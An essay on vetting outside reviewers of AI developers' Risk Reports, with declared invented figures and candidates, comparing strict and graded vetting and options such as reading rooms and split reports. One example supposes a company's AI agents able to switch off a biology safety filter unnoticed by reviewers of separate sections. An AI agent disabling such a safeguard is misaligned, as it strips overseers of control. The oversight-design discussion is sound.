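Suppose that 100 people in the United States could review the technical parts of a Risk Report well. A company with strict vetting refuses everyone in any of the categories below, while a company with graded vetting refuses only those whose interviews reveal a serious problem. The 35 per cent figure comes from The Economist's count. The other figures are invented, and the calculation treats the categories as independent.

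| Category | Refused under strict rules | Refused under graded rules |
|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 35% | 3% |
| Job at a frontier developer in the past two years | 20% | 5% |
| Conviction, or debt in collection | 10% | 1% |
| Unanswered question | 10% | 4% |

Left under strict rules: 100 × 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 42

Left under graded rules: 100 × 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.96 ≈ 88

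If we replace 35 per cent with the 15 per cent found among GPT-5's contributors, the strict rules would leave 55 people. Either number is more than the handful a review needs, but people's expertise varies. If only three people understood a particular kind of test, the strict rules would have about a one in five chance of excluding all three, compared with about one in 500 under the graded rules.

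Six invented candidates show who these people might be. Each has offered to review a Risk Report with sections on biological weapons and automated AI research. In this example, the strict rules also exclude foreign citizens, people paid by foreign governments and people with close relatives in China. They don't mention consulting for investors, and neither do the published rules for AI reviewers.

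| Candidate | What the checks find | Strict rules | Graded rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning evaluator | American citizen, born in China; parents live in Wuhan | Refused | Sees evidence; sees methods only on company premises with a colleague |
| Biologist | British; works for Britain's AI Security Institute | Refused | Sees the biology section, with an export licence if the law requires one |
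| Safety engineer | Left OpenAI five months ago | Refused | Answers one narrow technical question under someone else's lead |
| Statistician | Convicted of trespass at a protest nine years ago; repaying a $30,000 medical debt; wants a pause in AI development | Refused | Sees everything the review requires |
| Privacy researcher | Declares all jobs and income; refuses questions about health and past relationships | Refused | Sees evidence but not methods, after confirming no ties to the company's staff |
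| Retired defence official | Long-held clearance and no debts; advises a hedge fund for $80,000 a year | Accepted | Refused until the consulting ends |

The strict rules leave only the official, who may not be able to judge either section and is the only candidate an investor already pays for advice. If the company also asked about ties to investors, nobody would be left. The graded rules leave five people who together can judge both sections, or six if the official gives up the hedge fund work.

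I chose candidates who each had something to explain, but many people in a real pool would have nothing to explain. The strict rules also have one advantage. Somebody in Wuhan might be threatening the evaluator's parents, and no interviewer could be sure of finding out. The company avoids that small risk completely by refusing the evaluator. Under the graded rules, it accepts the risk to get a reviewer who understands the models, and reduces the possible harm by controlling what the evaluator can take away.

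### Ways to keep excluded people useful

An escorted reading room lets someone study a document without taking a copy. American courts use a similar arrangement when one technology company sues another. Under the model order of the federal court for Northern California, the opposing side's experts can inspect secret source code on a secured computer with no internet connection and request paper copies of limited parts. Toner suggests a comparable arrangement for AI, with auditors working in the company's facilities under a confidentiality agreement.

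Reading rooms protect long documents better than short ideas. Toner notes that the secrets of training a model often fit into a few sentences, which researchers carry in their heads from one employer to the next. A room would therefore suit the evaluator with parents in Wuhan, who might need to read thousands of pages of test transcripts, better than the engineer who has just left OpenAI and may soon join another developer. Reviewers in a reading room also cannot rerun an analysis or consult a colleague. In 2016 German members of parliament could read drafts of a planned trade agreement with the United States in a guarded room at a ministry, but only for two hours at a time and without experts. A reviewer under those conditions would struggle to check whether a report's claims were true.

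A summary without methods can go to many more people, including the privacy researcher. It might say that a model failed to help with a dangerous step in 200 attempts, without giving the prompts. But readers then can't tell whether the model is safe or the testers didn't try hard enough. Someone outside the company who has seen the full test should write the summary, or at least confirm that it is fair. Toner argues that the safety information of most public interest overlaps very little with trade secrets, so companies could often make these summaries quite detailed.

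Splitting a report among reviewers lets each one avoid the sections that would be a problem for them. Anthropic allows reviewers to divide a report by expertise, and the same freedom could help with foreign ties and export rules. Khawam and Schnabel note that US arms-export rules have a policy of denying licences for Chinese nationals, so a Chinese citizen who passed vetting perfectly still could not see some weapons-related outputs. That person could still review the section on automated research. But if the report is split, nobody may see how the sections fit together, so at least one reviewer should read all of it. For example, if the biology section relies on a filter, and only the research section shows that the company's own agents can switch that filter off, each reviewer could approve their part and both would miss the danger.

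In a mixed team, only some members see the most sensitive material. The others can still question the reasoning, suggest further tests and ask why a result changed. If two members of a team of six see a method, and each has an independent 40 per cent chance of noticing a flaw in it, the team has a 64 per cent chance of catching the flaw, compared with 95 per cent if all six could look. The two also gain a lot of influence, since their colleagues can't check what they report. If the company chooses who sees this material by ancestry or nationality, it may also violate discrimination law. It should choose according to each person's ties and the needs of the review, and the published review should state how many of its authors saw the material.
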